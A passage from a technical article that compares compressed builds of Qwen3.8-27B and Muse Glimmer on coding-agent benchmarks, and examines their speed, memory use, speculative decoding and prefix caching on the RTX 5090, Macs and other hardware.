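| Copy | Tester | Bits per weight | DeepSWE tasks solved | Terminal-Bench score |
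|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsloth UD-IQ4_XS | Unsloth | 4.16 | 90% | 94% |
| Unsloth UD-Q3_K_XL | Unsloth | 3.80 | 93% | 96% |
| GSQ-RCO IQ3_S | Unsloth | 3.50 | 88% | 93% |
| GSQ-RCO IQ3_XXS | Unsloth | 3.00 | 63% | 87% |
| EXL3 2.20 | Unsloth | 2.91 | 24% | 73% |
| Unsloth UD-Q2_K_XL | Unsloth | 2.85 | 72% | 90% |
| Unsloth UD-IQ2_XS | Unsloth | 2.27 | 32% | 69% |
| NariQ 3.0 | Kim | 3.00 | 107% | 102% |
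| NariQ 2.5 | Kim | 2.50 | 105% | 96% |
| NariQ 2.0 | Kim | 2.00 | 75% | 84% |

Short tests can miss this damage. GSQ-RCO IQ3_XXS scored 96.9 percent on AIME, the mathematics contest, against 97.7 for the full model, but it solved only 63 percent as many DeepSWE tasks. The slightly larger GSQ-RCO IQ3_S had 99.43 percent of the full model's score in ByteShape's comparison but solved 88 percent as many DeepSWE tasks. The IQ3_S shortfall is about five tasks out of 113 and could be chance, but the IQ3_XXS shortfall of about 17 is much harder to explain that way.

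The table also supports ByteShape's point about divergence. Kim found that EXL3 2.20 diverged less from the original model on coding-agent sessions (0.048) than a 2.5-bit GSQ-RCO build did (0.062). But EXL3 2.20 solved only 11 DeepSWE tasks, while the GSQ-RCO build solved 19.

Most of the evidence suggests that compressing the models to about four bits does little harm. Unsloth's 4-bit copy solved 90 percent as many tasks as the full model, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Kim also cites results for Nvidia's NVFP4 copy, which scored within 1.6 points of the full model on Terminal-Bench and solved at least as many DeepSWE tasks.

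### How NariQ works

Kim starts from trellis coding, an existing technique that encodes weights in sequence, so that the values available to each weight depend on the codes before it. This gives a finer choice of values for the same number of bits. At 2 bits per weight, trellis coding has an average squared error of 0.069 on data that follows a bell curve, close to the theoretical minimum of 0.063. Better codes could therefore reduce this error only slightly, so Kim looks for gains by changing what the compression is designed to preserve.

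Many methods calibrate on short pieces of web text and give every token equal weight. Kim instead recorded the 16-bit model at work as a coding agent. Such sessions consist largely of files and tool outputs that the model only reads. NariQ keeps this material as context but minimizes the divergence only at the tokens the model wrote:

loss = average over model-written tokens of KL(16-bit model ‖ compressed model)

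The method then estimates how much each part of the network adds to this loss. Removing one bit per weight roughly quadruples a part's rounding error, so NariQ can predict the loss at each precision and search for the best allocation of bits within the size limit. Every linear layer keeps at least 2 bits per weight, because results at 1 bit were much worse than estimated.

NariQ treats the output layer separately. This layer has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, but only about 13 percent of those tokens appeared in the text the model wrote in the recorded sessions. NariQ sorts the rows into 16 bands and gives more bits to the rows for tokens the model is more likely to use. This lowered the divergence of the 3-bit copy by 12 percent. Rows for rare tokens keep at least 2 bits, because cutting them to 1 bit made the model worse in other languages.

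Finally, Kim tuned the scales on a mix of 70 percent coding sessions and 30 percent general material. An early 2-bit copy tuned only on coding had scored 77.3 percent on AIME. Adding the general material raised the score to 86.0, still well below the full model's 97.7.

### How far the NariQ results go

The 3-bit NariQ file is 10.1 GB and the 2.5-bit file is 8.4 GB, without the part that handles images. The 3-bit model solved 47 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks, the 2.5-bit model 46, and the full model 44. Compression is unlikely to have improved the model, so these results are effectively a tie. The 2-bit model, a 6.8 GB file, was clearly worse and solved 33.

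A tie in a test of this size does not rule out a real loss. On Terminal-Bench, the 2.5-bit copy scored 2.4 points below the full model, with a standard error of 3.2, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 4. Kim ran the model in Claude Code and gave it one attempt at each DeepSWE task, while Unsloth used a simpler harness and at least three attempts. The lead over the other 3-bit copies is large, but nobody has confirmed it by running all the copies in the same setup.

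NariQ files need Kim's modified version of llama.cpp, which is tuned for one generation of Nvidia cards and runs more slowly on others. On Nvidia cards older than the RTX 30 series, the computer's main processor does the work instead.

### Muse Glimmer and the gap between the models

Across 15 common benchmarks, Meta measured an average loss of 0.2 percent for its 19.7 GB build of Muse Glimmer and 1.0 percent for the 16.8 GB build. These averages could hide a serious weakness, since a 15 percent drop on one benchmark and no change on the other 14 would also average 1 percent. Meta says it checked that compression causes "minimum to no degradation on agentic tasks", but it gives no separate scores for them, so the effect can't be compared with the DeepSWE results for Qwen3.8-27B.

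Even so, Qwen3.8-27B almost certainly keeps its lead in command-line work at four bits. If it kept 94 percent of its Terminal-Bench 2.1 score, the share Unsloth measured for its 4-bit copy, it would fall from the 73.0 in Alibaba's table to about 69. That is still 17 points above Muse Glimmer's uncompressed score of 51.7. To lose the lead, Qwen3.8-27B would have to fall to 71 percent of its full score, and only the 2.27-bit copy in the table above fell that far.

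Compression is more likely to change narrow leads. Chance could already explain Qwen3.8-27B's lead on IFBench, and a 1 percent loss in either model's score could noticeably change that lead. For web research and many kinds of tool use, where Muse Glimmer compared best with the previous Qwen model, no one has published scores for compressed copies of both models.

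## Tests on the RTX 5090 and the limits set by software

Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, enough for a 4-bit build of either model and a good deal of context. Jeffrey Kampman's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*, published by Tom's Hardware on September 8, 2026, examines which hardware and software Qwen3.8-27B needs to run well. It looks at whether a machine has enough memory left for a useful context and whether it stays fast once the context fills up, since the model's file size doesn't show either. Speed matters more for agents than for chat, because a program can act on text much faster than a person can read it.

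Kampman tested graphics cards in a desktop PC with a Ryzen 7 9800X3D processor and 64 GB of main memory, running Ubuntu 26.04. He also tested machines with unified memory, including Nvidia's DGX Spark, Apple's Mac Studio and AMD's Ryzen AI Halo. He measured speed with MTP on and off where possible, but some machines didn't have enough memory to use MTP with every engine. He concludes in the headline that memory capacity alone can't make up for severe bottlenecks in software and inference engines.

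The free part of the article ends before any results, so only paying members can see Kampman's speeds, the engines he compared and the bottlenecks he found. Other people have published enough measurements from the same card to check his conclusion, though they used different builds and settings. Almost all of these measurements are of Qwen3.8-27B.

### The decode ceiling

The RTX 5090 can read about 1.8 TB per second from its memory, or 1,792 GB to be exact. It has to read about 17 GB of weights to write one token, so without speculative decoding the ceiling for a single conversation is:

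1,792 ÷ 17 ≈ 105 tokens per second

Real speeds are lower. ByteShape measured many builds on the RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card with 96 GB of memory and the same bandwidth as the RTX 5090. The table compares the time each token took with the time the card would need to read the file once. Three of the file sizes are estimates based on the builds' bits per weight.

| Build | File size | Tokens per second | Time per token | Time to read the file | Remaining time |
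|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteShape GPU-1 | 8.7 GB | 116.1 | 8.6 ms | 4.9 ms | 3.7 ms |
| ByteShape GPU-4 | 11.0 GB | 101.1 | 9.9 ms | 6.1 ms | 3.8 ms |
| ByteShape GPU-5 | 13.1 GB | 90.4 | 11.1 ms | 7.3 ms | 3.8 ms |
| Unsloth UD-Q4_K_M | 16.3 GB | 78.6 | 12.7 ms | 9.1 ms | 3.6 ms |
| Unsloth UD-Q5_K_XL | 20.8 GB | 65.5 | 15.3 ms | 11.6 ms | 3.7 ms |

The remaining time, about 3.7 ms, is almost the same for every build. The split is approximate because the card doesn't need every part of the file for each token, but it explains why shrinking a model increases its speed less than the ceiling suggests. GPU-1 is less than half the size of UD-Q5_K_XL and should be 2.4 times as fast, but it is only 1.8 times as fast. The remaining time is presumably spent on calculation and on starting the many small operations each token requires, and better software can shorten it.

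The ceiling on speed also falls as a conversation grows, because the card has to read the KV cache as well as the weights for each token. In *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4*, the Hugging Face user bernhardbrieger measured a drop from 55.9 tokens per second with 8,192 tokens of context to 47.8 with 163,560, on an RTX 5090 with an 8-bit cache. The longer context adds 5.1 GB of cache, which takes about 2.8 ms to read at full bandwidth. The measured time per token rose by 3.0 ms, so reading the cache accounts for nearly all of the slowdown.

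Muse Glimmer should slow down less than Qwen3.8-27B as the context grows, because its cache is much smaller. With 131,072 tokens of context and a 16-bit cache, Qwen3.8-27B has to read another 8.6 GB per token, which lowers its ceiling from 105 to 70 tokens per second. Muse Glimmer's cache would be about 1.8 GB at that length, which would lower the ceiling for its 16.8 GB build from 107 to 96 tokens per second.

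### Fitting the context into 32 GB

Qwen3.8-27B's cache grows by 64 KiB per token, or by half that if the engine stores it at 8 bits instead of 16.

| Context | 16-bit cache | With 17 GB of weights | 8-bit cache | With 17 GB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 tokens | 2.1 GB | 19.1 GB | 1.1 GB | 18.1 GB |
| 131,072 tokens | 8.6 GB | 25.6 GB | 4.3 GB | 21.3 GB |
| 262,144 tokens | 17.2 GB | 34.2 GB | 8.6 GB | 25.6 GB |

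The full context doesn't fit with a 16-bit cache. A 32 GB card holds about 34.4 billion bytes, because memory makers count in binary gigabytes, but the engine needs some of that as working memory and the operating system often uses some for the display. An 8-bit cache leaves almost 9 GB free for the image encoder, a drafter or a less compressed copy of the model.

*Qwen3.8-27B requirements* (Popular AI, 2026) says 24 GB works, 32 GB is comfortable and 48 GB removes most of the compromises. By the same arithmetic, a 24 GB card could hold the 4-bit build and 131,072 tokens of 8-bit cache, with about 4 GB left over.

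Muse Glimmer fits on the RTX 5090 more easily than Qwen3.8-27B. Meta's larger build, its image file, its drafter and a 16-bit cache for 131,072 tokens take up about 24.5 GB in total, so users don't have to compress the cache or choose between the drafter and a long context.

For Qwen3.8-27B, that choice depends on which 4-bit build the owner picks. gittensor-model-hub's *Qwen3.8-27B-NVFP4-RTX5090* describes a build designed for this card and compares it with Unsloth's NVFP4 build. Both use an 8-bit cache. The first takes up 18.8 GB and leaves room for 275,941 tokens of cache, more than the full native context. Unsloth's build keeps more of the model at 8 bits, so it takes up 22.7 GB and leaves room for only 77,184 tokens.

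The difference in weights, about 4 GB, accounts for only part of that gap, because the extra cache takes up about 6.5 GB. The rest probably depends on how much of the card's memory each engine reserved for other purposes. The vLLM setting that limits its share of graphics memory makes a large difference by itself. At 97 percent, gittensor-model-hub's build has room for 275,941 tokens, but at 90 percent it has room for about 205,000, too few for the native context.

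Both builds answered 45 of 60 test questions correctly, but a test this small would reveal only a very large difference in quality. There is little public evidence on how an 8-bit cache affects quality over a long context. In one check, bernhardbrieger hid a word in a text of about 46,000 tokens, and the model found it.

### How speculative decoding exceeds the ceiling

The ceiling is calculated for one token per reading of the weights. Speculative decoding can produce more because a drafter guesses the next tokens and the full model checks them all in one pass. The engine keeps the guesses before the first wrong one and replaces that one with the full model's choice. If all the guesses are right, the full model adds one more token, so every pass yields at least one.

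Suppose the drafter guesses three tokens, and each has a 70 percent chance of being right if the ones before it were. The average number of tokens per pass is:

1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ = 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.343 ≈ 2.5

If drafting and checking took no extra time, the ceiling of 105 tokens per second would rise to about 266. Under the same formula, each guess added to the draft yields fewer tokens than the one before. A fourth would add only 0.24 tokens per pass, and the engine would have to draft and check it every time.

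The output keeps its quality because the full model checks every guess. When the engine always picks the most probable token, it accepts a guess only if the full model would have picked the same one. With random sampling, the standard method compares the two models' probabilities. If the drafter gave a token 60 percent and the full model gives it 30 percent, the engine accepts it half the time. After a rejection, the engine draws a replacement from the tokens to which the drafter gave a lower probability than the full model did. Each token then has exactly the same chance of appearing as it would without a drafter.

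gittensor-model-hub measured the effect on one RTX 5090 with 240 prompts. It compared the built-in MTP part with DSpark, a small separate drafter trained on this particular build. Dividing the tokens per pass by the speed gives the time per pass.

| Drafter | Tokens per pass | Time per pass | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 12.3 ms | 81.6 |
| built-in MTP | 2.76 | 20.1 ms | 136.9 |
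| DSpark | 2.89 | 18.5 ms | 155.8 |

Drafting and checking make each pass 50 to 65 percent longer, so 2.8 tokens per pass don't make the model 2.8 times as fast. Even so, both drafters take the card well past its ceiling. (The page also gives the speed without a drafter as 80.6, from a separate run.)

The gain depends heavily on the kind of text. DSpark averaged 4.4 tokens per pass on mathematics, 3.8 on code and 2.5 in ordinary chat. It did best when the model issued several tool calls at once (5.1), because their format is predictable, and less well when one tool call depended on the result of another (2.8). It averaged only 2.3 on long contexts, probably because its training examples stopped at 2,048 tokens. Speed tests on mathematics or coding prompts therefore overstate how much any drafter helps in ordinary chat, and an agent deep in a long session will also gain less.

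### MTP, DFlash2 and the memory they need

ByteShape compared MTP with DFlash2, a successor to the method behind Muse Glimmer's drafter. Both methods sped up all five of ByteShape's builds on all six cards it tested. DFlash2 was usually faster, but it needs a separate 1.1 GB file, uses more memory, and doesn't work with images in llama.cpp. ByteShape recommends DFlash2 for text when there is memory to spare, and MTP when memory is short or the user needs images.

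DFlash2 proposes seven tokens at once, and a small selector then looks for the best path through the candidates, a step that Muse Glimmer's drafter lacks. According to the software company MindStudio, DFlash2 made Qwen3.8-27B 3.43 times as fast on an H200, a data-centre chip, while MTP made it 2.59 times as fast. The test used school mathematics problems, whose answers are easy to draft.

DFlash also speeds up older cards. ai-suka's *DFlash on RTX 3090* (2026) reports on Qwen3.5-27B, an earlier model of the same size. An RTX 3090 generated at most about 37.7 tokens per second with any engine without DFlash, but averaged 129.5 on a coding test with the original DFlash. That is faster than an RTX 5090 runs Qwen3.8-27B without a drafter.

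DSpark leaves less memory for context. With it, gittensor-model-hub's build can handle only about 116,000 tokens on the RTX 5090 instead of 262,144. The drafter itself is just 1.4 GB, but it also needs its own cache. With this setup, the owner of a 32 GB card can therefore have the full context or almost double the speed, but not both.

gittensor-model-hub lists MTP at 5.53 GB, four times as much as DSpark, even though MTP is part of the model and should need less memory. According to bernhardbrieger, the MTP part has 425 million parameters, while the table that turns tokens into vectors and the output layer have 1.27 billion each. At 16 bits per parameter, the three together take up 5.9 billion bytes, or 5.5 binary gigabytes, so the engine was probably loading second copies of the table and the output layer, which were already in memory.

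By contrast, the MTP part can take up as little as 0.3 GB in the files that Atomic Chat made for llama.cpp, according to a commenter on Qwen's model page who examined them. The commenter also pointed out that people who make such files compress the MTP part along with everything else, and that the usual quality tests don't measure the effect because they don't run the MTP part. Compressing it badly wouldn't make the answers worse, but more of its guesses would fail and the model would run more slowly.

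### One card, very different speeds

Public results for Qwen3.8-27B on a single RTX 5090 differ by a factor of six, even among builds of about 19 to 23 GB. *Still 141 tok/s Per Stream at 8-Way Concurrency*, an article about a home server with two of these cards, reports the fastest result and also quotes a figure from SGLang's documentation. The other results come from gittensor-model-hub and bernhardbrieger.

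| Build | Engine | Drafter | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsloth NVFP4 | SGLang | none | 42.4 |
| bernhardbrieger NVFP4 | vLLM 0.28.0 | none | 55.9 |
| gittensor-model-hub NVFP4 | vLLM 0.27.1 | none | 80.6 |
| gittensor-model-hub NVFP4 | vLLM 0.27.1 | DSpark | 155.8 |
| SGLang's documentation, build not named | SGLang | DFlash2 | 206.1 |
| NVFP4 build on the home server | modified SGLang | DFlash2 | 256 |

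The prompts differed, and the figure of 256 probably comes from a mathematics test, so the lower rows make DFlash2's advantage look larger than it is. Still, the card's memory and bandwidth were the same in every row.

gittensor-model-hub attributes the difference between 80.6 and 42.4 to the size of Unsloth's build. Its weights take up 21 percent more memory, which would lower the speed to about 67 tokens per second if bandwidth were the only limit. The two builds also ran in different engines, and that or the different number format must explain the rest. The result doesn't show that SGLang is slow in general, since the fastest results in the table also come from SGLang.

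The builds from gittensor-model-hub and bernhardbrieger can be compared more directly. Both are NVFP4 builds of 19 to 20 GB, and both ran in vLLM with reasoning off and no drafter. With a context of a little over 60,000 tokens, gittensor-model-hub's build was 40 percent faster, writing 74.3 tokens per second against 53.0 for bernhardbrieger's. They read prompts of that length at almost the same speed, about 7,000 tokens per second.

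The likely cause is the choice of kernels, the small programs that do the multiplications on the card. vLLM's default NVFP4 kernels must be compiled on the user's machine, which bernhardbrieger found could use up all the main memory of a 32 GB computer and hang the engine. bernhardbrieger therefore switched to precompiled kernels, while gittensor-model-hub kept the default ones and advises limiting how many compile at once. The two setups also used different versions of vLLM, so the kernels may not explain the whole difference in speed. Someone with the slower setup would see no obvious sign that anything was wrong.

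According to FriendliAI's page for another compressed copy, vLLM's code for DFlash2 won't start if the model's output layer is quantized. Unsloth's NVFP4 build stores that layer at 8 bits, so it can't use DFlash2 in vLLM with any settings. The owner of the home server got around the same problem with a modified version of SGLang.

Compressing a model can remove its MTP part. The Transformers library, which many people use to load models, discards this part of Qwen3.8-27B. To load the MTP part in vLLM, bernhardbrieger had to copy it back into the finished build and add an entry to the configuration file. A copy without these repairs works normally but can't use MTP.

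Software support has improved quickly. In April 2026, Hessling tried to run the previous Qwen model on an RTX 5090 with speculative decoding, expecting 85 to 120 tokens per second (*Qwen3.6-27B speed analysis*). Every method he tried failed, and he went back to plain llama.cpp, which ran at 52.1 tokens per second. By late May, llama.cpp had built-in support for MTP. Four months after Hessling's attempt, others were running Qwen3.8-27B on the same card at least three times as fast as he had run the older model, partly because they used smaller files.

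MTP has not always helped. njannasch's *MTP Speculative Decoding Actually Works on MoE* reports that MTP made a mixture-of-experts model 47 percent faster on a 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti but made the dense 27B model 42 percent slower. ByteShape later found speed gains from MTP on an RTX 5060 Ti with its own builds of Qwen3.8-27B, the largest of which is 13.1 GB. Newer software may explain the difference, or njannasch's copy of the model may have left too little memory for drafting.

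### Equal memory on other machines

AMD's Radeon AI Pro R9700 also has 32 GB of memory, and in July 2026 it cost about $1,880, less than half the $4,130 that the workstation maker Puget Systems listed for an RTX 5090. But the AMD card's memory bandwidth is only 640 GB per second, so it can generate at most about 38 tokens per second with a 17 GB build. An engine can exceed this hardware limit only with speculative decoding.

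A second card doesn't necessarily increase the maximum speed. *Qwen3.8 27B OnlyText GGUF* reports that two R9700s, with 64 GB between them, ran a Q4_K_M build at 23.9 tokens per second, or 39.8 with MTP. The software had put half of the layers on each card, so one card waited while the other worked, and together they read the weights no faster than one card would. The same page cites a faster result from AMD, 51.8 tokens per second with MTP on a single R9700 in a different setup, although that figure may come from easier text.

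Small desktop computers with unified memory have more memory than the RTX 5090 but are much slower. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) reports tests by the website StorageReview in which a Corsair machine was the fastest for one user, at 19.8 tokens per second. An ASUS machine was the fastest with eight requests running at once, at 40.0 tokens per second in total.

Public figures for the DGX Spark, one of the machines that Kampman tested, follow the same rule about file size. In *Qwen3.8-27B on DGX Spark using vllm*, a post on Nvidia's forum, a 23.4 GB NVFP4 build ran 29 to 34 percent faster than a 30.9 GB 8-bit build. The 8-bit file is 32 percent larger, so the gain is about what would be expected if bandwidth alone limited speed. Software can also affect speed on this hardware. *Qwen3.8-27B DFlash2 on 2× DGX Spark (GB10)* reports that two of these machines generated 135 tokens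 per second for a single user, with DFlash2 and a custom version of vLLM that takes an hour or two to build.

### Reading the prompt

Most published speeds are for decode, but an agent can spend more time on prefill. bernhardbrieger measured both on the RTX 5090, with prompts that the engine had never seen before:

| Prompt | Time to first token | Prefill, tokens per second | Decode, tokens per second |
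|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 tokens | 0.6 s | 13,503 | 55.9 |
| 32,768 tokens | 3.4 s | 9,746 | 54.9 |
| 65,536 tokens | 9.3 s | 7,045 | 53.0 |
| 131,072 tokens | 29.8 s | 4,404 | 49.5 |
| 163,560 tokens | 43.0 s | 3,801 | 47.8 |

A prompt 16 times as long takes 49 times as long to read, because the full-attention layers compare each token with all the earlier ones. The longest prompt in gittensor-model-hub's tests had 242,686 tokens and took 90 seconds to read.

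Suppose an agent with 131,072 tokens of context writes a 256-token tool call. It needs about 30 seconds to read the context (prefill) and 5 seconds to write the call. A drafter that doubled the decode speed would save less than 3 of those 35 seconds, since speculative decoding doesn't speed up prefill.

An agent resends its entire history with every call. If it starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code, makes 50 calls, and adds 1,000 tokens after each, it submits about 2.2 million tokens in total, of which only 69,000 are new. With prefix caching, the engine keeps its earlier results and processes only the new tokens. In bernhardbrieger's measurements, each token beyond the first 131,072 added about 0.4 ms, so reading 1,000 new ones would take less than half a second. With caching, the 35-second call would take about 6 seconds.

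Prefix caching works only if the beginning of the prompt stays exactly the same. If an agent program puts the current time at the top of its instructions, the engine has to process the whole prompt again on every call. The saved results also have to stay in memory between calls, so a larger cache helps even when no single conversation needs all of it.

### A day on a server with two RTX 5090s

The home server's log for August 23 shows how much this matters in real use. Over about a day, agents sent the model roughly 224 million tokens and the model wrote 2.25 million, a ratio of 100 to 1. The engine already had 182 million of the incoming tokens in its prefix cache and had to process only about 42 million. That is still 19 tokens read for each one written. (The article credits an AI model with writing the text, and it gives an average cache-hit rate of 96 percent, but its own totals work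 out to 81 percent. The daily rate may be an average over requests of different sizes.)

The server spent about 3.8 hours writing. At 7,000 tokens per second, the rough speed of one card with prompts of 65,000 tokens, reading the 42 million new tokens would take 1.7 hours. Without prefix caching, the server would have had to read all 224 million tokens, which would take almost nine hours, far longer than the writing. A faster drafter would have done little to shorten the reading.

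The second card added less speed than its price suggests. The software split every layer between the two cards so that both could read their share of the weights at the same time, which in principle doubles the bandwidth. For one user, though, the speed rose only 10 percent, from 256 to 282 tokens per second. The article says that the connection between the cards doesn't slow decode, but such a small gain means that something other than reading the weights had become the main limit.

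The benefits were greater for several requests at once. Eight simultaneous requests got 141 tokens per second each by the article's count, and 962 in total when the time for reading the prompts is included. The engine can reach this total because it serves every request in the batch each time it reads the weights. The two cards together had room for 706,621 tokens of cache, enough for two full-length conversations and part of a third.

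One RTX 5090 also handles simultaneous requests well. With short prompts and no drafter, gittensor-model-hub's build generated 80.6 tokens per second for a single request and 68.2 for each of 16 simultaneous requests, with a total of 1,029. An agent that can split its work into independent parts, such as reading 16 separate files, can finish much sooner on the same card. Most chat programs send one request at a time, so they don't use this capacity.

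## Speed on laptops and small desktop computers

Meta says Muse Glimmer runs on a Mac or on a PC with a single consumer graphics card, as Verdict reported at the launch. Many laptops fit that description but can't run the model well. The 4-bit build of either model takes up about 17 GB, and the computer also needs memory for the context, the operating system and other open programs.

### Which laptops have enough memory

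A laptop with 16 GB of memory can't hold a 17 GB file in memory. TerminalBytes' *Run Qwen3.8 27B locally* (2026), a blogger's account of using the model at home, suggests a 2-bit build for 16 GB laptops and describes 32 GB as comfortable for a 4-bit build.

A MacBook with 24 GB of memory is a poor fit. By default, macOS lets the graphics unit use only about two thirds of the memory on smaller machines. That is roughly 17 GB on this one, and the weights alone would fill it. The owner can raise the limit, but that leaves very little memory for other programs. On a 32 GB MacBook, the default limit is about 23 GB, which is enough for Qwen3.8-27B with 131,072 tokens of context if the engine stores the cache at 8 bits. The full context with a 16-bit cache needs a 48 GB machine.

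Windows laptops with a separate graphics card often have plenty of main memory but too little VRAM. StorageReview's *Dell Pro Precision 7 16 Intel Review* covers a high-end workstation laptop with 64 GB of main memory and a 12 GB graphics card. If 10 GB of the weights went on the card, the other 7 GB would stay in main memory, which in a laptop like this can be read at about 137 GB per second. Reading those 7 GB would take 51 milliseconds per token, so the laptop would generate fewer than 20 tokens per second even if everything else took no time. A few laptop cards have enough VRAM for all the weights, such as the laptop RTX 5090, which has 24 GB, 8 GB less than the desktop version.

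Some Windows laptops now have unified memory, as Macs do. Dell sells the XPS 16 Creator Edition with Nvidia's RTX Spark chip and up to 128 GB of memory. On computers with AMD's Ryzen AI Max chips, the owner assigns part of the memory to graphics, and AMD recommends about 24 GB for Qwen3.8-27B. That would leave only 8 GB for Windows on a 32 GB machine.

"Laptop model" is therefore a fair description for owners of a 32 GB MacBook, a Windows laptop with more than 32 GB of unified memory, or one of the few laptops with a 24 GB graphics card, but not for most laptop owners.

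### Published speeds

Meta timed Muse Glimmer on an RTX 5090 and on two MacBooks, where it used ExecuTorch, an engine for running models on personal devices. PyTorch's *Fast, On Device Agentic AI with Muse Glimmer on ExecuTorch* (2026) gives a result for another Mac. The results for Qwen3.8-27B come from TerminalBytes, AMD and StorageReview, a site that tests business hardware. Voltgrid News collected StorageReview's results in November 2026.

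The bandwidths in the table are the chip makers' specifications, for the faster version where a chip comes in two.

| Source | Machine | Bandwidth, GB per second | Build | Engine | Drafting | Prompt length | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | MacBook, M4 Max | 546 | Muse Glimmer, 16.8 GB | ExecuTorch | off / DFlash | not stated | 23.7 / 37.8 |
| Meta | MacBook, M5 Max | 614 | Muse Glimmer, 16.8 GB | ExecuTorch | off / DFlash | not stated | 26.6 / 50.2 |
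| Meta | PC, RTX 5090 | 1,792 | Muse Glimmer, 16.8 GB | llama.cpp | off / DFlash | not stated | 74.9 / 233.4 |
| PyTorch | Mac, M5 Pro, 64 GB | 307 | Muse Glimmer, size not stated | ExecuTorch | off / DFlash | text and an image | 21.6 / 33.0 |
| TerminalBytes | Mac Studio, M3 Ultra | 819 | Qwen3.8-27B Q4_K_M, 17 GB | Ollama | not stated | short questions | 14.0 |
| AMD | Mini PC, Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 256 | Qwen3.8-27B, not stated | llama.cpp | MTP, 4 tokens | not stated | 24.5 |
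| AMD | PC, Radeon AI PRO R9700 | 640 | Qwen3.8-27B, not stated | llama.cpp | MTP, 2 tokens | not stated | 51.8 |
| Voltgrid News | Corsair FlexPrime V20C | 608 | Qwen3.8-27B Q4_K_M | llama.cpp | not stated | 8,192 tokens | 19.8 |
| Voltgrid News | ASUS ProArt GR1X | not stated | Qwen3.8-27B Q4_K_M | llama.cpp | not stated | not stated | 13.1 |
| Voltgrid News | MSI EdgeMesa N | not stated | Qwen3.8-27B Q4_K_M | llama.cpp | not stated | not stated | 13.0 |
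| Voltgrid News | Dell Pro Precision GB10, 64 GB | 273 | Qwen3.8-27B Q4_K_M | llama.cpp | not stated | 8,192 tokens | 11.0 |

### Muse Glimmer on MacBooks

In Meta's own tests, its drafter made Muse Glimmer 3.1 times as fast on the RTX 5090, 1.59 times on the M4 Max and 1.89 times on the M5 Max. (Meta truncates the last two to 1.5 and 1.8.) Meta sent one request at a time and averaged the results over what it calls a diverse set of prompts. The model always picked the most probable token, but Meta recommends random sampling for normal use. Random sampling usually makes a drafter's guesses fail more often, so the gains in normal use will probably be somewhat smaller.

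Without the drafter, speed closely follows memory bandwidth. Both MacBooks reached 73 percent of their decode ceilings, and the RTX 5090 reached 70 percent of its ceiling. The M5 Max has 12 percent more memory bandwidth than the M4 Max and generated tokens 12 percent faster.

With the drafter, the M5 Max was 33 percent faster than the M4 Max. Checking several guesses in one pass takes more calculation but hardly any more reading from memory, and Apple added matrix-multiplication hardware to the M5's graphics cores. The RTX 5090 has far more computing power than the M5 Max, which probably explains most of its larger gain. The machines also used different engines, and Meta doesn't say how many tokens the drafter proposed at a time on each one.

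A second engine, SGLang, gives almost the same result on the RTX 5090. LMSYS's *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports 236 tokens per second for one user, with an NVFP4 build and the drafter. LMSYS, which develops SGLang, worked with Meta on the launch, so this isn't an independent check.

PyTorch's result for the M5 Pro, 21.6 tokens per second without a drafter, is harder to accept. At 307 GB per second, the chip could read a 16.8 GB file only 18 times per second. The demonstration may have used a smaller build, or the result may be labeled with the wrong chip.

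Meta argues in its launch text, which IT-Online reprinted, that an agent "that takes minutes to reply" interrupts real work. An average task on Artificial Analysis' newer index requires an estimated 26,000 tokens of output. At the speeds Meta measured with the drafter, writing them would take 11 minutes on the M4 Max, 9 on the M5 Max and 2 on the RTX 5090. An agent spreads these tokens over many steps, so the wait at each step is much shorter. Meta gives no figures for battery life or for speed after a laptop has been running hot for an hour.

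### Qwen3.8-27B on a Mac Studio

TerminalBytes compared Qwen3.8-27B with Qwen3.6-27B on a Mac Studio with an M3 Ultra chip and 256 GB of unified memory. The blogger used Ollama, a popular program for running local models, and 4-bit files of almost the same size. Both models got the same technical questions, and the blogger timed five runs of each.

| | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed, tokens per second | 28.6 | 14.0 |
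| Range over five runs | 28.5–28.8 | 13.2–15.4 |
| Tokens per answer | 1,950–3,340 | 890–1,090 |
| Time for one example answer | 72 s | 67 s |

The newer model generated tokens at half the speed but needed far fewer of them, so the example answers took about the same time. These were short questions, so the result doesn't contradict the complaints about overthinking.

Qwen3.8-27B has the same mix of Gated DeltaNet and full-attention layers as Qwen3.6-27B, so its low speed must come from some other difference in the files or in how Ollama ran them. TerminalBytes blames this hybrid attention, saying that it is new and that Ollama's code for Apple chips doesn't yet handle it well. But the architecture label TerminalBytes found in the model's file is `qwen35`, after the even older Qwen3.5. The hardware isn't the limit, because the M3 Ultra could read a 17 GB file 48 times per second. If Qwen3.8-27B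 reached the same share of that ceiling as Muse Glimmer did on the MacBooks, it would run at about 35 tokens per second.

The blogger also ran a 6.7 GB, 1-bit build directly in llama.cpp. It generated 27.2 tokens per second and got facts right, but when asked for a simple command, it went back and forth between alternatives for 400 tokens without settling on one.

TerminalBytes also gives rare figures for prefill on a Mac. The 4-bit build read prompts at 93 tokens per second in Ollama, and the 1-bit build read them at 309 in llama.cpp. Because the engines differed, compression may not be the cause of the gap. At those rates, an 8,192-token prompt would take 88 seconds with the 4-bit build and 27 with the 1-bit build. It took 0.6 seconds in bernhardbrieger's test on an RTX 5090. The Mac is much further behind the RTX 5090 in reading prompts than in generating text, which is a serious drawback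 for agents. Prefix caching helps within a session, but according to PyTorch, ExecuTorch's first release for Muse Glimmer can't share cached prompts between sessions, so two agents that start from the same long instructions would each have to read them.

By the time of the article, the model had been running in the background on the Mac Studio for ten days. It condensed news feeds into a morning digest, renamed and filed scanned documents to make them searchable, and wrote other summaries. The blogger calls it the first local model "I've trusted enough to leave alone with mundane stuff". Speed hardly matters here because nobody is waiting. At 14 tokens per second, a hundred 1,000-token summaries take about two hours to write, so they can easily run overnight. Ten days of one person's use is weak evidence of how often the model makes mistakes, but it shows that a slow machine can be useful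 for such work.

### AMD's figures and StorageReview's tests

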